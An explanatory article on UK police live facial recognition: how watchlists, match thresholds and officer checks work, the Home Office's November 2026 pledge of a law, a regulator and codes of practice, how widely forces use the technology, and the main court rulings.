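# The UK's promised law on police live facial recognition

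## How does live facial recognition work?

In *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (4 November 2026), the UK Home Office, the government department in charge of policing in England and Wales, promised a new watchdog, a statutory code of practice and a specific law on police use of facial recognition. Civil liberty groups were calling the technology "intrusive" and "indiscriminate" at the time, TechRadar reported in *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*. Most of the dispute is about live facial recognition (LFR), in which cameras scan the faces of everyone passing and immediately compare them with a list of people the police are looking for.

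The groups involved include Big Brother Watch, which campaigns on privacy, and Liberty, a human rights organisation. Big Brother Watch's director, Silkie Carlo, has attended LFR deployments in London to monitor them. Liberty's free legal advice includes a public guide, *Police use of facial recognition technology*, to people's rights when a camera picks them out.

### Before the cameras go on

An LFR deployment begins with a watchlist, the set of face images against which the system compares passers-by, so it can find only people the police have already decided to look for. The best-documented practice is that of the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force and, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), the largest user of facial recognition in the UK. The Met's LFR policy took effect on 11 September 2024. The High Court examined it in detail in *R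 (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), when it dismissed a challenge by Ms Carlo and a Londoner, Shaun Thompson. In November 2026, the Met's website still carried a notice that the force was reviewing its LFR documents, that new ones were due by March 2026, and that the existing ones stay in force until the review ends.

An officer who wants to use LFR applies in writing to an authorising officer, who must refuse any disproportionate deployment. The policy allows three purposes: policing a hotspot, protecting an event or critical infrastructure, and acting on specific intelligence. The purpose determines where the cameras may be placed and whose faces may go on the watchlist.

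| Purpose | Where | Who may be on the watchlist |
|---|---|---|
| Crime hotspot | At the hotspot, or on access routes within about 300 metres | Suspects in the types of offence authorised for that hotspot; suspects in serious crime; people the courts want; people under certain court orders; offenders under multi-agency public protection arrangements |
| Missing person hotspot | As above | All missing people the Met is seeking |
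| Protective security operation | Within the site or event, up to about 300 metres from its boundary, or near its transport access points | Suspects in serious crime or in offences that threaten public safety; people with convictions or cautions under terrorism, explosives or national security law; people the courts want; people under relevant court orders or travel bans; offenders under public protection arrangements; people sought for counter-terrorism border examinations |
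| Specific intelligence | Where intelligence suggests that the person is likely to be | Suspects in serious crime; people the courts want; offenders under public protection arrangements; missing people; vulnerable people who need help to stay safe; some victims of serious crime |

To find crime hotspots, the Met divides London into a fixed grid of hexagons, each 400 metres from corner to corner. It scores each hexagon by the number of crimes over three years, the harm they caused and the number of days on which they happened. A hexagon qualifies as a hotspot if its crime rate, or the rate at which crime there is rising, is in the top quarter for the local command area. Because the comparison is local, even a quiet command area has hotspots. An authorising officer can attach offence types to a hotspot, ranging from terrorism and firearms to theft, drugs, immigration offences and damage to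 property.

The people on these lists are not all wanted by the police, although the Home Office tends to describe them that way. A Met watchlist can include a victim of serious crime if officers need to find them for an investigation or for their own safety. It can also include someone who is obeying a court order, because the police may want to check that they still are. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, the Home Office says, police used facial recognition to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested 7 of them for breaches.

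The faces on the list mostly come from police files. British Transport Police, which covers the railways, says in its *LFR Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2026) that it will use custody images, the photographs police take of people they have arrested, to make sure the pictures are good enough. The Met draws up a new list for each deployment, no more than 24 hours beforehand, according to its June 2026 statement *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*.

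Police then position the camera. Its field of view is larger than the area in which it can capture faces reliably, which the Met calls the "zone of recognition". Signs announcing LFR must stand outside that zone, so that people can read them before the system scans their faces. The force should also give notice on its website and social media beforehand, except in urgent cases or where notice would reveal the intelligence behind the operation.

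### From a face to an alert

The software looks for faces in each frame of the cameras' video. It turns each face it detects into a biometric template, a string of numbers that a computer can compare with other templates. Developers train the software on large collections of photographs so that pictures of the same person produce similar templates and pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. A single number in a template seldom corresponds to anything a person would name, such as the width of a nose. Templates are also specific to the software that made them, so a force that changes its algorithm has to compute new ones from the original photographs, as the Met notes in its policy on searches of stored images, *MPS RFR Policy Document*.

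Before a deployment, the system computes a template for every image on the watchlist. During the deployment, it compares each passer-by's template with all of them and gives each pair a similarity score. If a score exceeds a threshold between 0 and 1 that the police set in advance, the system raises an alert. The score measures likeness on the software's own scale, so 0.64 does not mean a 64% chance that the two faces belong to the same person.

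A very high threshold can miss people who are on the watchlist, as in the example below of five passers-by with invented scores. Each score is the person's highest against anyone on the list.

| Passer-by (invented) | On the watchlist? | Highest score | Threshold 0.60 | Threshold 0.64 | Threshold 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, with a recent custody photo | Yes | 0.81 | Correct alert | Correct alert | Correct alert |
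| B, with an old photo, head turned | Yes | 0.62 | Correct alert | Missed | Missed |
| C, brother of a man on the list | No | 0.66 | False alert | False alert | No alert |
| D, a chance lookalike | No | 0.61 | False alert | No alert | No alert |
| E, who resembles nobody on it | No | 0.35 | No alert | No alert | No alert |

At a threshold of 0.60, the system finds both people on the list but wrongly flags C and D. Raising the threshold to 0.64 stops the false alert for D, but the system then misses B. At 0.70 it makes no false alerts but still misses B. No threshold gets all five people right, because C, who is not on the list, scores higher than B, who is. Better photographs and software help by separating the scores of people on the list from those of everyone else. Where the scores still overlap, the police have to choose between more false alerts and more missed matches.

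The Met raised its threshold from 0.6, which it had used from January 2020 until June 2024, to 0.62 for part of July 2024 and then to 0.64 from 25 July 2024. Based on the table, these increases should have reduced false alerts but caused the system to miss more people on the watchlist. The force's records show false alerts, because officers see each alert and can find out that it was wrong. They don't show missed matches, because the system treats a missed person like any other stranger and deletes the template. To measure how many people it misses, a force has to test the system on people whose identity it already knows.

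A longer watchlist also leads to more false matches, because each passer-by is more likely to resemble someone on it. When the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the Met's system at a threshold of 0.6, the rate of false matches was about ten times higher with a list of 10,000 people than with a list of 1,000.

### The officer's check

When the system raises an alert, a specially trained officer sees the face from the camera beside the face from the watchlist. The officer decides whether the match is plausible, allowing for things like poor light, and then whether to approach the person. Another officer watches the video feed to check that the system is working. Faces in the feed are blurred unless they have triggered an alert.

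Under Met policy, officers must not stop someone automatically because of an alert, although they are generally expected to speak to the person. They should not arrest, search or detain anyone on the basis of an alert alone, and should make further enquiries first. If the person does not cooperate and the officer honestly believes that an arrest or detention cannot wait, the officer may make those enquiries afterwards, but must do so as soon as practicable.

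On 23 February 2024, under the Met's earlier policy, Mr Thompson walked past a deployment near London Bridge station. The system matched him with his brother, who was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for his arrest. According to Holgate and Farbey, officers doubted that they had the right man but still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened him with arrest. The encounter ended after officers had checked the brother's police record and Mr Thompson had shown them a picture of his passport on his phone. The human check prevented a wrongful arrest, but only after he had been stopped and questioned.

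### What the police keep

If a face triggers no alert, the Met's system immediately and automatically deletes its template. The Met deletes the watchlist as soon as practicable, and within 24 hours at most. It deletes the ordinary video footage within 31 days, subject to some exceptions. In its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025), the Home Office wrote that where there is no match "the image is deleted immediately". Under the Met's policy, this is true of the template but not necessarily of the footage.

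The published rule is looser for people who do trigger an alert. According to a Metropolitan Police leaflet from October 2023, which predates the current policy, the force keeps their biometric information only when there is "a policing need for it". Footage of them is subject to the same 31-day limit, again with exceptions.

The Data Protection Act 2018 counts data as biometric if technical processing of a person's physical characteristics makes it possible to identify that person uniquely. Data protection law therefore covers every scan, including the great majority that lead to nothing, and the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces it. The Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, Professor William Webster, separately oversees police biometrics and public camera use in England and Wales. He responded to the government's plans on 17 November 2026 in *Commissioner's statement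 on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). The plans would affect his own office, since the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026) proposes to merge the existing oversight roles into the new watchdog.

### Searches of one face at a time

Police also use facial recognition in two ways that do not involve scanning crowds. In retrospective facial recognition, an investigator searches a database of known faces for a match to a stored image, such as a CCTV still or a frame from a phone video. Nationally, this is usually the Police National Database, which holds more than 16.5 million facial records, according to POST. The Met also has its own system, in which a trained user selects the face of interest and the software compares it with the force's custody images and returns a ranked list. The user then judges whether any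 result is a viable match. Met policy treats a viable match as a lead to investigate, not as proof of identity.

The system deletes the template if a live scan finds no match, but after an unsuccessful retrospective search the Met may keep the image in what it calls an "Unsolved Crime Cache" and compare it with the images in later searches. Every three, six or nine months, depending on the offence, staff must review whether they still need the image.

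Operator-initiated facial recognition is the newest of the three. An officer photographs one person with a phone app and checks the picture against police images on the spot, mainly to identify someone who cannot or will not give a name. South Wales and Gwent Police use it, and the Met has begun a six-month trial with a small number of officers. The public learned of the London trial in February 2026, when the Mayor confirmed it under questioning by Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the London Assembly. A press release about her questions, *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026), calls the devices "live", which is a common source of confusion. They work in near real time, but an officer points them at one chosen person, whereas an LFR camera scans whoever walks by.

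### Vans and lampposts

Police in Britain have mostly used LFR from marked vans with cameras on the roof. The Met has also begun to fix cameras to lampposts and other street furniture, first in a pilot in Croydon, south London. The matching works in the same way, but officers watch the video remotely, which frees the vans for use elsewhere. The Met can move the fixed cameras as crime patterns shift, Computer Weekly reported in June 2026, and the force says that it switches them on only during deployments, when officers are on the street to respond to alerts. Big Brother Watch (2026) nevertheless called the spread of fixed cameras "an alarming escalation". Only the Met's own policy keeps these cameras switched off between deployments, whereas a van has to drive away at the end of a shift.

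## What did the government promise in November 2026?

At present the Met can rewrite its own LFR policy. On 4 November 2026 the Home Office announced plans for Parliament to set some of the limits on police facial recognition and for a new regulator to enforce them. It promised a specific law, an independent watchdog, independent testing for bias, a statutory code of practice for the police and a separate code for businesses. None of these commitments binds a police force yet. They depend largely on a bill that ministers had not put before Parliament by mid-November.

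### How the promise came about

Yvette Cooper, then Home Secretary, first announced a legal framework for police facial recognition in July 2025, according to *Civil society*, a June 2026 Computer Weekly report. In September 2025 Sarah Jones, the policing minister, acknowledged that police use of the technology lacked structure. In October 2025 the Met began piloting fixed cameras in Croydon, where Jones is an MP.

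On 4 December 2025, the Home Office opened a public consultation on which technologies and organisations a new law should cover, when police should be able to use the technologies, and how to keep each use proportionate to the harm it addressed. In a written statement to Parliament that day, the Home Office said it wanted a framework that would allow use "at significantly greater scale". Ministers already considered police use lawful. In the consultation paper, the Home Office argued for legislation on the grounds that the public should be able to understand the rules and the police should be able to follow them. Parliament had already made such rules for DNA and fingerprints.

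The consultation closed on 12 February 2026. In the consultation paper, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics*, the Home Office had promised to respond within 12 weeks, by early May. The King's Speech, in which the monarch reads out the government's programme for the new session of Parliament, followed on 13 May. In the accompanying notes, *The King's Speech 2026* (2026), the Prime Minister's Office included the framework in a Police Reform Bill. The government therefore committed itself to a bill before publishing the views it had received in the consultation.

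On 1 July a minister told the House of Lords that the consultation had closed "a few weeks back" and that the government was still analysing the responses, according to Hansard's *Counterterrorism* (2026). The consultation had closed nearly 20 weeks earlier. That month, the chair of the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee, Lord Foster of Bath, asked the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, to explain "why it's all taking so long". Mahmood replied that the policy needed more detailed work, that she wanted rules that could keep up with the technology, and that more would follow later in the year, as Biometric Update reported in *UK Home Secretary pressed over delays to facial recognition legislation*.

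The government published its response on 4 November, about six months late and nearly nine months after the consultation closed. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch complained that the government had sat on the submissions for over six months, according to *Sarah Jones sets new Uk Government Facial Recognition Safeguards for 2026* (Rhodes, 2026).

The announcement was the outcome of this consultation and not simply a reply to the critics, whom TechRadar put in its headline. Criticism did come first, and it probably helped. In May, in *Civil Liberties Risks to Watch For in the King's Speech* (2026), Big Brother Watch wrote that the Home Office had "finally agreed to our longstanding demand" for a law. The group wanted the law to reserve the technology for the most serious cases, while ministers wanted it also to give more forces the confidence to use facial recognition.

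### The law itself

The "specific law" would be part of the Police Reform Bill, not a separate Act. The Home Office says it will make clear that police use of facial recognition must be intelligence-led and proportionate, so that forces use it only "when officers believe wanted people could be present in an area". Jones promised "parameters and principles" and, according to Rhodes, said the legislation would define what the police can use the technology for, including catching wanted criminals and searching for missing people.

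Those two descriptions don't quite match. Missing people aren't wanted by the police, and presumably neither were most of the registered sex offenders whom officers stopped at the Notting Hill Carnival, an operation the Home Office presented as a success in the same announcement. Read literally, the "wanted people" test would rule out both uses. Ministers can hardly intend that, so the clause they put to Parliament will probably be wider than the sentence in the press release.

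The word "could" is also broad, since wanted people could be on a busy high street on almost any day. How far the test restricts the police will depend on what evidence an officer needs for that belief. One kind of evidence is a tip that a named suspect will be at a certain station. The Met's hotspots are based on more general evidence, the crime figures for a small area, and the Home Office did not say in its announcement whether such figures would be enough.

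To illustrate proportionality, Jones said that if she had an outstanding parking fine she would "not expect this technology to be used for that". Few people would disagree, so the example does little to clarify what counts as proportionate. Councils issue most parking penalties in England and Wales, and they recover them as civil debts without the police. The harder cases are offences such as theft, drugs and damage to property, for which the Met can already authorise a hotspot deployment. In April, Jones answered a parliamentary question about using LFR to find suspects in low-level offences, and said that an impact assessment would accompany the legislation. In the same written answer, *Police* (2026), she conceded that the Home Office had not formally assessed how the cameras affect local crime rates.

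The announcement focused on limits, but the Home Office's full response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), also promised "specific powers and obligations for those authorised to use these technologies". Forces currently rely on common law powers, court rulings and data protection law, as Mahmood told the Lords committee. An explicit power in an Act would make deployments easier to defend in court. The Home Office also wants the framework to support the "adoption of emerging biometric and overt surveillance technologies", so it still has the aim of wider use that it set out in December 2025. The framework would also apply to other public bodies, for law enforcement and some safeguarding work in England and Wales, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

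### A watchdog that can go to court

The new oversight body would advise on standards, scrutinise police use and make recommendations to ministers about emerging technologies and their risks. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the Home Office proposed in December 2025 that the body take on the role of the Forensic Science Regulator, who sets quality standards for forensic work in England and Wales, as well as that of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner.

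In May the Prime Minister's Office described a single expert regulator that would provide "independent advice and oversight", but did not mention enforcement. By November the Home Office was promising the regulator powers to "monitor compliance and enforce standards". The strongest power would apply in what the Home Office calls extreme cases, where a force fails to comply with the regulations. The regulator could then take enforcement action that might lead to an injunction, a court order preventing the force from using the technology.

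On that description, the watchdog would have to persuade a judge to order the cameras switched off, and the force could contest the case. An injunction is a serious sanction, since anyone who defies one risks punishment for contempt of court, but it is a cumbersome way to deal with an ordinary breach, such as a watchlist with the wrong people on it or a sign in the wrong place. The Home Office mentioned no lesser penalty in its announcement, such as a fine or a binding order from the watchdog, although the bill may still provide for one.

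### Testing for bias

The Home Office said any technology that law enforcement uses must be "rigorously and independently tested" against bias or discrimination by age, gender or race. It did not say in its announcement whether this duty would be in the Act or in a code, who would carry out the tests, or how large a difference between groups would count as a failure. That limit matters because software rarely performs identically for every group, and the size of any gap can depend on the threshold at which a force runs the system. According to EconoTimes, the government also wants systems to be based on sound science and kept under review, which implies that passing one test before purchase would not be enough.

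For some systems, the promise would make an existing practice compulsory. The Home Office says independent testing has already covered the algorithm in the LFR vans it pays for. It also says it has independently tested a new algorithm for retrospective searches, which forces can start to use in 2027, and calls this algorithm "highly accurate and without bias". The duty could matter more to forces that choose and buy their own software.

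### Two codes of practice

The police code would contain "clear standards and rules that all forces must abide by", and the government says it will develop the code in consultation with the new regulator. Ministers issue a statutory code under an Act of Parliament, which determines how strictly people must follow the code and what happens if they don't. Police in England and Wales already have a statutory code for overt cameras, the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice. Under the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 they must "have regard to" that code, but a failure to follow it does not by itself make them liable in court. The Home Office's "must abide by" sounds stronger, but if the bill repeats the 2012 wording, a force with a reason for departing from the new code could still do so.

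The second code would cover shops and other businesses that use facial recognition to tackle crime. Ministers seem to have decided on it late. In July, a member of the Lords committee pressed Mahmood on what the rules would be for a shop owner. She pointed to existing data protection law and said "it's not an unregulated space", Biometric Update reported. She declined to discuss the policy's design. By November her department had committed to the code but not to a way of enforcing it.

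### What would be in the Act

The table sets out where each subject would probably go, judging by the government's descriptions.

| Subject | Probably in the Act | Probably in a code | Open in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use by police | Permitted purposes, explicit powers, and a duty to be intelligence-led and proportionate | Operating standards for all forces | How officers should judge necessity and proportionality |
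| Watchdog | Its creation, functions and enforcement powers | Little or nothing | Its audit powers, budget and expertise, and how it would work with other regulators |
| Bias testing | Perhaps a general duty | Perhaps methods and standards | Who tests, and what counts as a pass |
| Businesses | The legal basis for a code | Rules for firms that use the technology against crime | Who enforces the rules |
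| Published data | Perhaps a duty to report | Perhaps the content of reports | Whether every force must publish, and what |

The division between primary legislation and the code is provisional. When the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner listed the gaps in the government's response on 17 November, he first asked which oversight mechanisms would go in each. He also asked who would decide whether a particular technology works and is acceptable.

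The choice affects how easily a later government could loosen the rules. MPs and peers can amend a bill line by line, but they normally accept or reject a code as a whole, and ministers can revise a code later without a new Act. A code therefore suits technical matters that change quickly, such as image quality or threshold settings. It is less suited to limiting whom the police may look for, because a future Home Secretary could widen the list with far less scrutiny.

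The code is also likely to be finished last, because the government wants to write it with the regulator. Parliament has to create the regulator first, unless ministers set up a shadow body in the meantime. MPs and peers may therefore have to vote on the general principles before they see the detailed rules.

Ministers have been noncommittal on some specific requests. On 1 July, a peer asked whether counter-terrorism deployments would have their own statutory authorisation, since the police currently use the same procedure for those as for deployments on the high street. According to Hansard, the minister called this a valid point and said that peers could test the proposals when the bill came forward. The Home Office did not address it in the November announcement. In May, an MP asked Jones to make all forces publish consistent data on LFR, as the Met does in an annual report. In her answer,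 also headed *Police* (2026), she said that the new framework would give "due consideration to reporting and transparency", but she did not promise that any data would be published.

### When it could become law

The Police Reform Bill had not reached Parliament by 17 November 2026, when the Commissioner wrote that he looked forward to seeing the details once it did. Biometric Update wrote in July that Mahmood had "introduced" the bill, but the government had only announced it then. Ministers gave no date for its introduction in the King's Speech notes or in the November announcement.

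Facial recognition is a small part of the bill. According to the Prime Minister's Office, the bill would also create a National Police Service, which would absorb the National Crime Agency and Counter Terrorism Policing. It would abolish the elected police and crime commissioners and lead to fewer, larger forces. Any of these changes could take up more of Parliament's time than facial recognition. In July, ministers were still waiting for the final report of Lord Hogan-Howe, whom they had asked to advise on the number of forces. A dispute over police mergers could delay the rules on facial recognition, even if nobody objected to those rules.

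Once ministers introduce the bill, both Houses have to pass it, which often takes about a year for legislation of this size. Ministers then have to bring the Act into force, appoint the regulator and issue the code, so new rules are unlikely to bind the police until well into 2027, and the code could easily take until 2028.

MPs may still be collecting evidence when the bill arrives. On 25 November the Commons Home Affairs Committee announced in *New inquiry* (2026) that it would examine how police forces use new technology, including LFR. It is taking written evidence until 3 February 2027. It asks, among other things, what governance would keep police use of technology proportionate and maintain public confidence.

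### The rules until then

The police can keep using LFR in the meantime. In a written answer of 5 January, *Police* (2026), Jones said there was already "an established basis" for LFR and listed the laws that forces must follow, including the Human Rights Act 1998, the Equality Act 2010, the Data Protection Act 2018 and the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. None of these is specifically about facial recognition. In June, she said in *Biometrics* (2026) that the government had issued no specific guidance on the ethical deployment of surveillance technologies. National guidance from the College of Policing, the professional body for the police, and each force's own policy supply most of the practical detail.

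Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch argued in December 2025 that a government serious about its consultation would halt police use until the consultation ended, according to Biometric Update. Ministers instead spent more than £11 million on 40 new live facial recognition units. In July Lord Foster asked Mahmood why she had allowed the police to move from vans to fixed cameras without what he considered a proper legal basis. She answered that the legal basis exists and that the new framework is meant to make practice consistent across the 43 forces of England and Wales. A force that buys its first van this winter will therefore operate it under the same general laws as before the announcement.

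## How widely do police in England and Wales use it?

By November 2026, at least 15 of the 43 territorial forces in England and Wales had used LFR. British Transport Police, which is not one of the 43, had tried it at railway stations. Most forces run LFR from vans. The Met also has fixed cameras in Croydon and planned to add more in the West End, London's main shopping and theatre district, by the end of the year. As of 5 December, it does not seem to have announced that those cameras were on.

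### From trials to a national programme

Police first tried live facial recognition (LFR) in London in 2016 and in south Wales in 2017, according to *Live facial recognition cameras may become 'commonplace' as police use soars* by Liberty Investigates, a journalism unit attached to Liberty. Use stayed occasional for years. Forces sent out LFR vans 63 times in 2023 and at least 256 times in 2024.

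In summer 2024, after riots in England, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that police would use facial recognition more widely. City AM reported in *Facial recognition vans rolled out across England in crime crackdown* that a year later the government provided ten vans for seven forces to share: Greater Manchester, West Yorkshire, Bedfordshire, Surrey, Sussex, Thames Valley and Hampshire. West Yorkshire Police did not use live facial recognition until 11 November 2025, in central Leeds, and Thames Valley and Hampshire started later.

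Statewatch's *England*, an article by a group that monitors civil liberties in Europe, lists 14 forces that had used LFR by about June 2026: the seven above, the Met, Essex, Cambridgeshire, Norfolk, Suffolk, North Wales and South Wales. Kent, which is not on the list, brings the total to 15. Its officers took LFR vans to Chatham town centre in November, according to Crow's Nest's *London's Metropolitan Police launched a…* (2026), an issue of a surveillance newsletter. Not all of these forces have their own vans. Cambridgeshire, for example, borrowed Bedfordshire's to scan shoppers in Peterborough.

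### The vans and the money

In the government's January 2026 white paper on police reform, a statement of its policy, the Home Office undertook to pay for 40 more vans, which would increase the number from ten to 50. Shabana Mahmood told MPs that this would be the "largest ever rollout" of LFR in England and Wales, the Morning Star reported in *Live facial recognition tech to be rolled out across Britain*. Fifty vans would be enough for every force to have one. According to Statewatch, it was not publicly known as of about June which forces would get the new vans, or when.

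The figure of ten probably excludes vans that forces had acquired themselves. Science & Technology in Policing's *Launch of PoliceAI* (2026) describes the 40 new units as "tripling current capacity", which implies an existing fleet of about 20. The total would then be closer to 60 than 50.

Until then, LFR had taken up a fairly small share of the budget. In *Government pledges to ramp up facial recognition and biometrics* (2025), the Home Office said it had spent £12.6 million on all kinds of facial recognition the previous year, with £2.8 million going to national LFR capabilities, including vans and pilots of fixed cameras. It had £6.6 million for the year then under way, more than half of it for a new national face-matching service. The 40 new units cost more than £11 million (at least £275,000 each), about four times the earlier yearly spending on LFR.

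Press reports about the vans tend to include larger sums that are mostly for other things. Biometric Update, in *UK announces largest ever facial recognition rollout as part of policing reforms*, reported £115 million over three years for a national centre for AI in policing. According to Science & Technology in Policing, the centre's budget was £75 million by June, part of a £140 million programme that also pays for the 40 units.

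### How many faces

Police forces publish their own figures for different periods, so someone has to add them up to get a national total. Liberty Investigates did this for 2024 and found that police had scanned nearly 4.7 million faces, more than twice as many as in 2023. The Home Office's first ten vans came later, so the total is almost certainly higher now.

Most of the later figures are for London. The Met's last annual report covered September 2024 to September 2025, according to the force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer*. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* put the number of faces scanned in that period at more than three million. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* gives a separate count for vans in Westminster, and the Met's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live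 facial recognition pilot* gives one for the fixed cameras in Croydon.

| Where | Period | Deployments | Faces scanned | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forces using LFR | 2023 | 63 | Less than half the 2024 figure | Liberty Investigates |
| All forces using LFR | 2024 | At least 256 | Nearly 4.7 million | Liberty Investigates |
| Essex | 2024 and 2025 | Not given | 2.2 million | The Guardian, quoted by Statewatch |
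| London (the Met) | September 2024 to September 2025 | Not given | More than 3 million | BBC |
| Westminster, vans | 2025 | 34 | More than 1 million | Biometric Update |
| Croydon, fixed cameras | October 2025 to March 2026 | 24 | More than 470,000 | Metropolitan Police |
| London | January to April 2026 | Not given | 1.7 million | Statewatch |

The rows overlap, so they can't be added together. If the last row is right, police in London were scanning faces at a rate of about five million a year, well above the rate in the Met's annual report. I would not rely heavily on that row, though.

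Statewatch also reports 44 arrests, which looks too low because the Croydon cameras alone seem to have led to about 70 between January and March. The figures may therefore not cover every deployment. The Met told Statewatch that its next annual report was due around October 2026, but on 19 November the latest one listed on its website was still the 2025 report.

All these figures count faces, not different people. Someone who walks by five times adds five to the total.

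The totals also depend heavily on where police put the cameras. On 12 December 2025, police in Manchester city centre scanned 40,766 faces in under six hours and compared them with a watchlist of 9,233, according to Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026). The next day, they scanned 1,824 in four hours at Pendleton Precinct.

### From vans to fixed cameras

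The Croydon pilot used cameras at the north and south ends of the high street. In January 2026, halfway through, the Met said in *100 arrests following new Live Facial Recognition pilot in Croydon* that it had "no plans to extend the pilot to other areas" and would evaluate it in the coming months. When the pilot ended, the force kept the cameras in regular use and published headline results, including 173 arrests. It had not released the full evaluation when Statewatch wrote about the pilot.

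In June the Met announced that it would install fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by December and work with councils to speed up the rollout across London from 2027. The Guardian reported plans for six more areas in the coming year, according to a press summary by Big Brother Watch (2026). Businesses may provide some of the money. New West End Company, which represents local firms, said in the Met's announcement that it was exploring funding with the police.

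In August the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, said he wanted permanent cameras on Oxford Street as part of his plan to pedestrianise it, according to another Big Brother Watch summary. By October the press was reporting that the cameras would start scanning shoppers in December, as the newsletter Crow's Nest noted in *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026). The word "permanent" comes from the newspapers, and the Met still intends to move its cameras around.

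Cameras fixed to lampposts do not necessarily scan more people than cameras on vans. In Croydon, the Met made 173 arrests in six months, one for every 35 minutes of scanning, or about 100 hours in total. The cameras were therefore on for a little over 2% of the time, in sessions of about four hours, roughly once a week. They scanned just under 20,000 faces per session, while the vans in Westminster averaged about 30,000.

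Police can add hours more easily with fixed cameras than with vans. A van can be in only one place at a time, and somebody has to drive it there and set it up. Once cameras are on the lampposts, the main limit is the number of officers available to respond to alerts. If the Met ran the two Croydon sites for eight hours every day, at the pilot's average rate the cameras would scan nearly 7 million faces in six months, more than all forces together scanned in 2024. The real number would probably be lower, because the Met presumably chose busy times for the pilot, but it would still be many times 470,000.

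Daily use would also mean scanning the same people repeatedly. A commuter who passed active cameras twice every working day would be scanned more than 400 times a year, while a shopper who occasionally passes a facial recognition van may be scanned a few times.

The West End plan is much larger than the pilot. Its dozens of cameras will scan hundreds of thousands of faces a day, according to Foot (2026), in *Liberty slams Met on facial recognition*. At 200,000 a day, they would scan more faces in three days than Croydon's cameras did in six months.

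### Protests, the carnival and stations

The Met first used LFR in a protest policing operation in mid-May 2026, for the Unite the Kingdom rally in London organised by the far-right activist Stephen Yaxley-Lennon, known as Tommy Robinson. Deputy Assistant Commissioner James Harman said beforehand that the cameras would be in an area of Camden that people going to the rally were likely to use. Police already film demonstrations routinely and can run the footage through retrospective facial recognition. With LFR they can pick people out on their way to a protest, which critics fear will deter some from going.

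In August, police used facial recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival, a street festival in west London. The Home Office presented the operation as a success in its November announcement.

British Transport Police had scanned more than 330,000 faces at London railway stations by June without a correct alert, according to Big Brother Watch's summary of a report in the newspaper *Metro* (2026). The force nevertheless announced that it would extend the trial to London Underground stations (*BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*).

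### Facial recognition on officers' phones

In November 2026 the Met began a six-month trial of operator-initiated facial recognition, nearly nine months after the Mayor confirmed the plan. It gave 100 officers an app, which they can use to photograph a suspect without consent and compare the picture with one million custody images, according to Crow's Nest's summary of the Independent's report. The budget was about £763,000, Computer Weekly reported in February, or about £7,600 for each of about 100 devices. The officers work on the front line and in custody suites, where they may also use the app to help assess whether a detained person is a danger to themselves or others.

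The trial will produce far fewer scans than LFR. If every officer in it checked ten people a day, the daily total would be 1,000 scans, fewer than the Croydon cameras averaged in 15 minutes. But an officer can use a phone on any street, without a sign to warn people or a van they could avoid. Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch (2026) objected that people don't generally have to identify themselves to the police, and said the app could turn them into "walking ID cards". She called for a halt to new deployments until Parliament passes a law.

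*Police expand use of facial recognition apps* (Wilding and Dathan, 2026) reported in May that other forces were adopting similar apps ahead of a possible national rollout. At least one force had also discussed running facial recognition on live video from officers' body-worn cameras, and using drone cameras to identify people at protests.

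## What does existing law require, and what have the courts decided?

Police in England and Wales have expanded their use of LFR under general laws, most of which Parliament passed before any British force had used it. Two court cases have settled much of how those laws apply. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found that the force had used LFR unlawfully, largely because it had not made clear enough whom it could look for and where. In April 2026, the judges Holgate and Farbey found that the Met had made this clear, and they upheld its policy.

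### The laws that apply now

The police's power to use LFR comes from the common law, which judges develop through their decisions. Police officers have a common law duty to prevent and detect crime, and they may obtain and store information to do so. They need a statute for physically intrusive methods, such as taking fingerprints or a DNA swab. In the Bridges case in 2019, the High Court held that scanning a face in the street is not intrusive in this sense, because officers don't have to touch anyone or enter any property. By the time of the appeal, Mr Bridges accepted that the police had the power to use LFR, and so did Mr Thompson and Ms Carlo in the later case. The argument has been about the limits on that power, which come from several sources.

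| Source | What the police must do | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Act 1998 | Interfere with private life, free expression or peaceful assembly only under clear rules, and only as far as is necessary and proportionate | The courts |
| Data Protection Act 2018, Part 3 | Process biometric data only where "strictly necessary" for law enforcement, keep a suitable policy document, and assess the risks beforehand | The ICO and the courts |
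| Equality Act 2010, section 149 | Have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination | The courts and the Equality and Human Rights Commission |
| Protection of Freedoms Act 2012 | Have regard to the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice | Courts can take a failure into account, but the commissioner can only encourage compliance |
| College of Policing codes and guidance | Have regard to national standards on police information and on LFR | Mainly the forces themselves |

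The Data Protection Act has the strictest wording. Because LFR uses biometric data to identify people, a force must show that it is strictly necessary, not just useful. The High Court accepted in 2019 that South Wales Police met this test. The Information Commissioner tried to reopen the point on appeal, but the Court of Appeal held that her arguments fell outside the case, and nobody raised it in 2026. No appeal court has therefore decided whether police use of LFR is strictly necessary.

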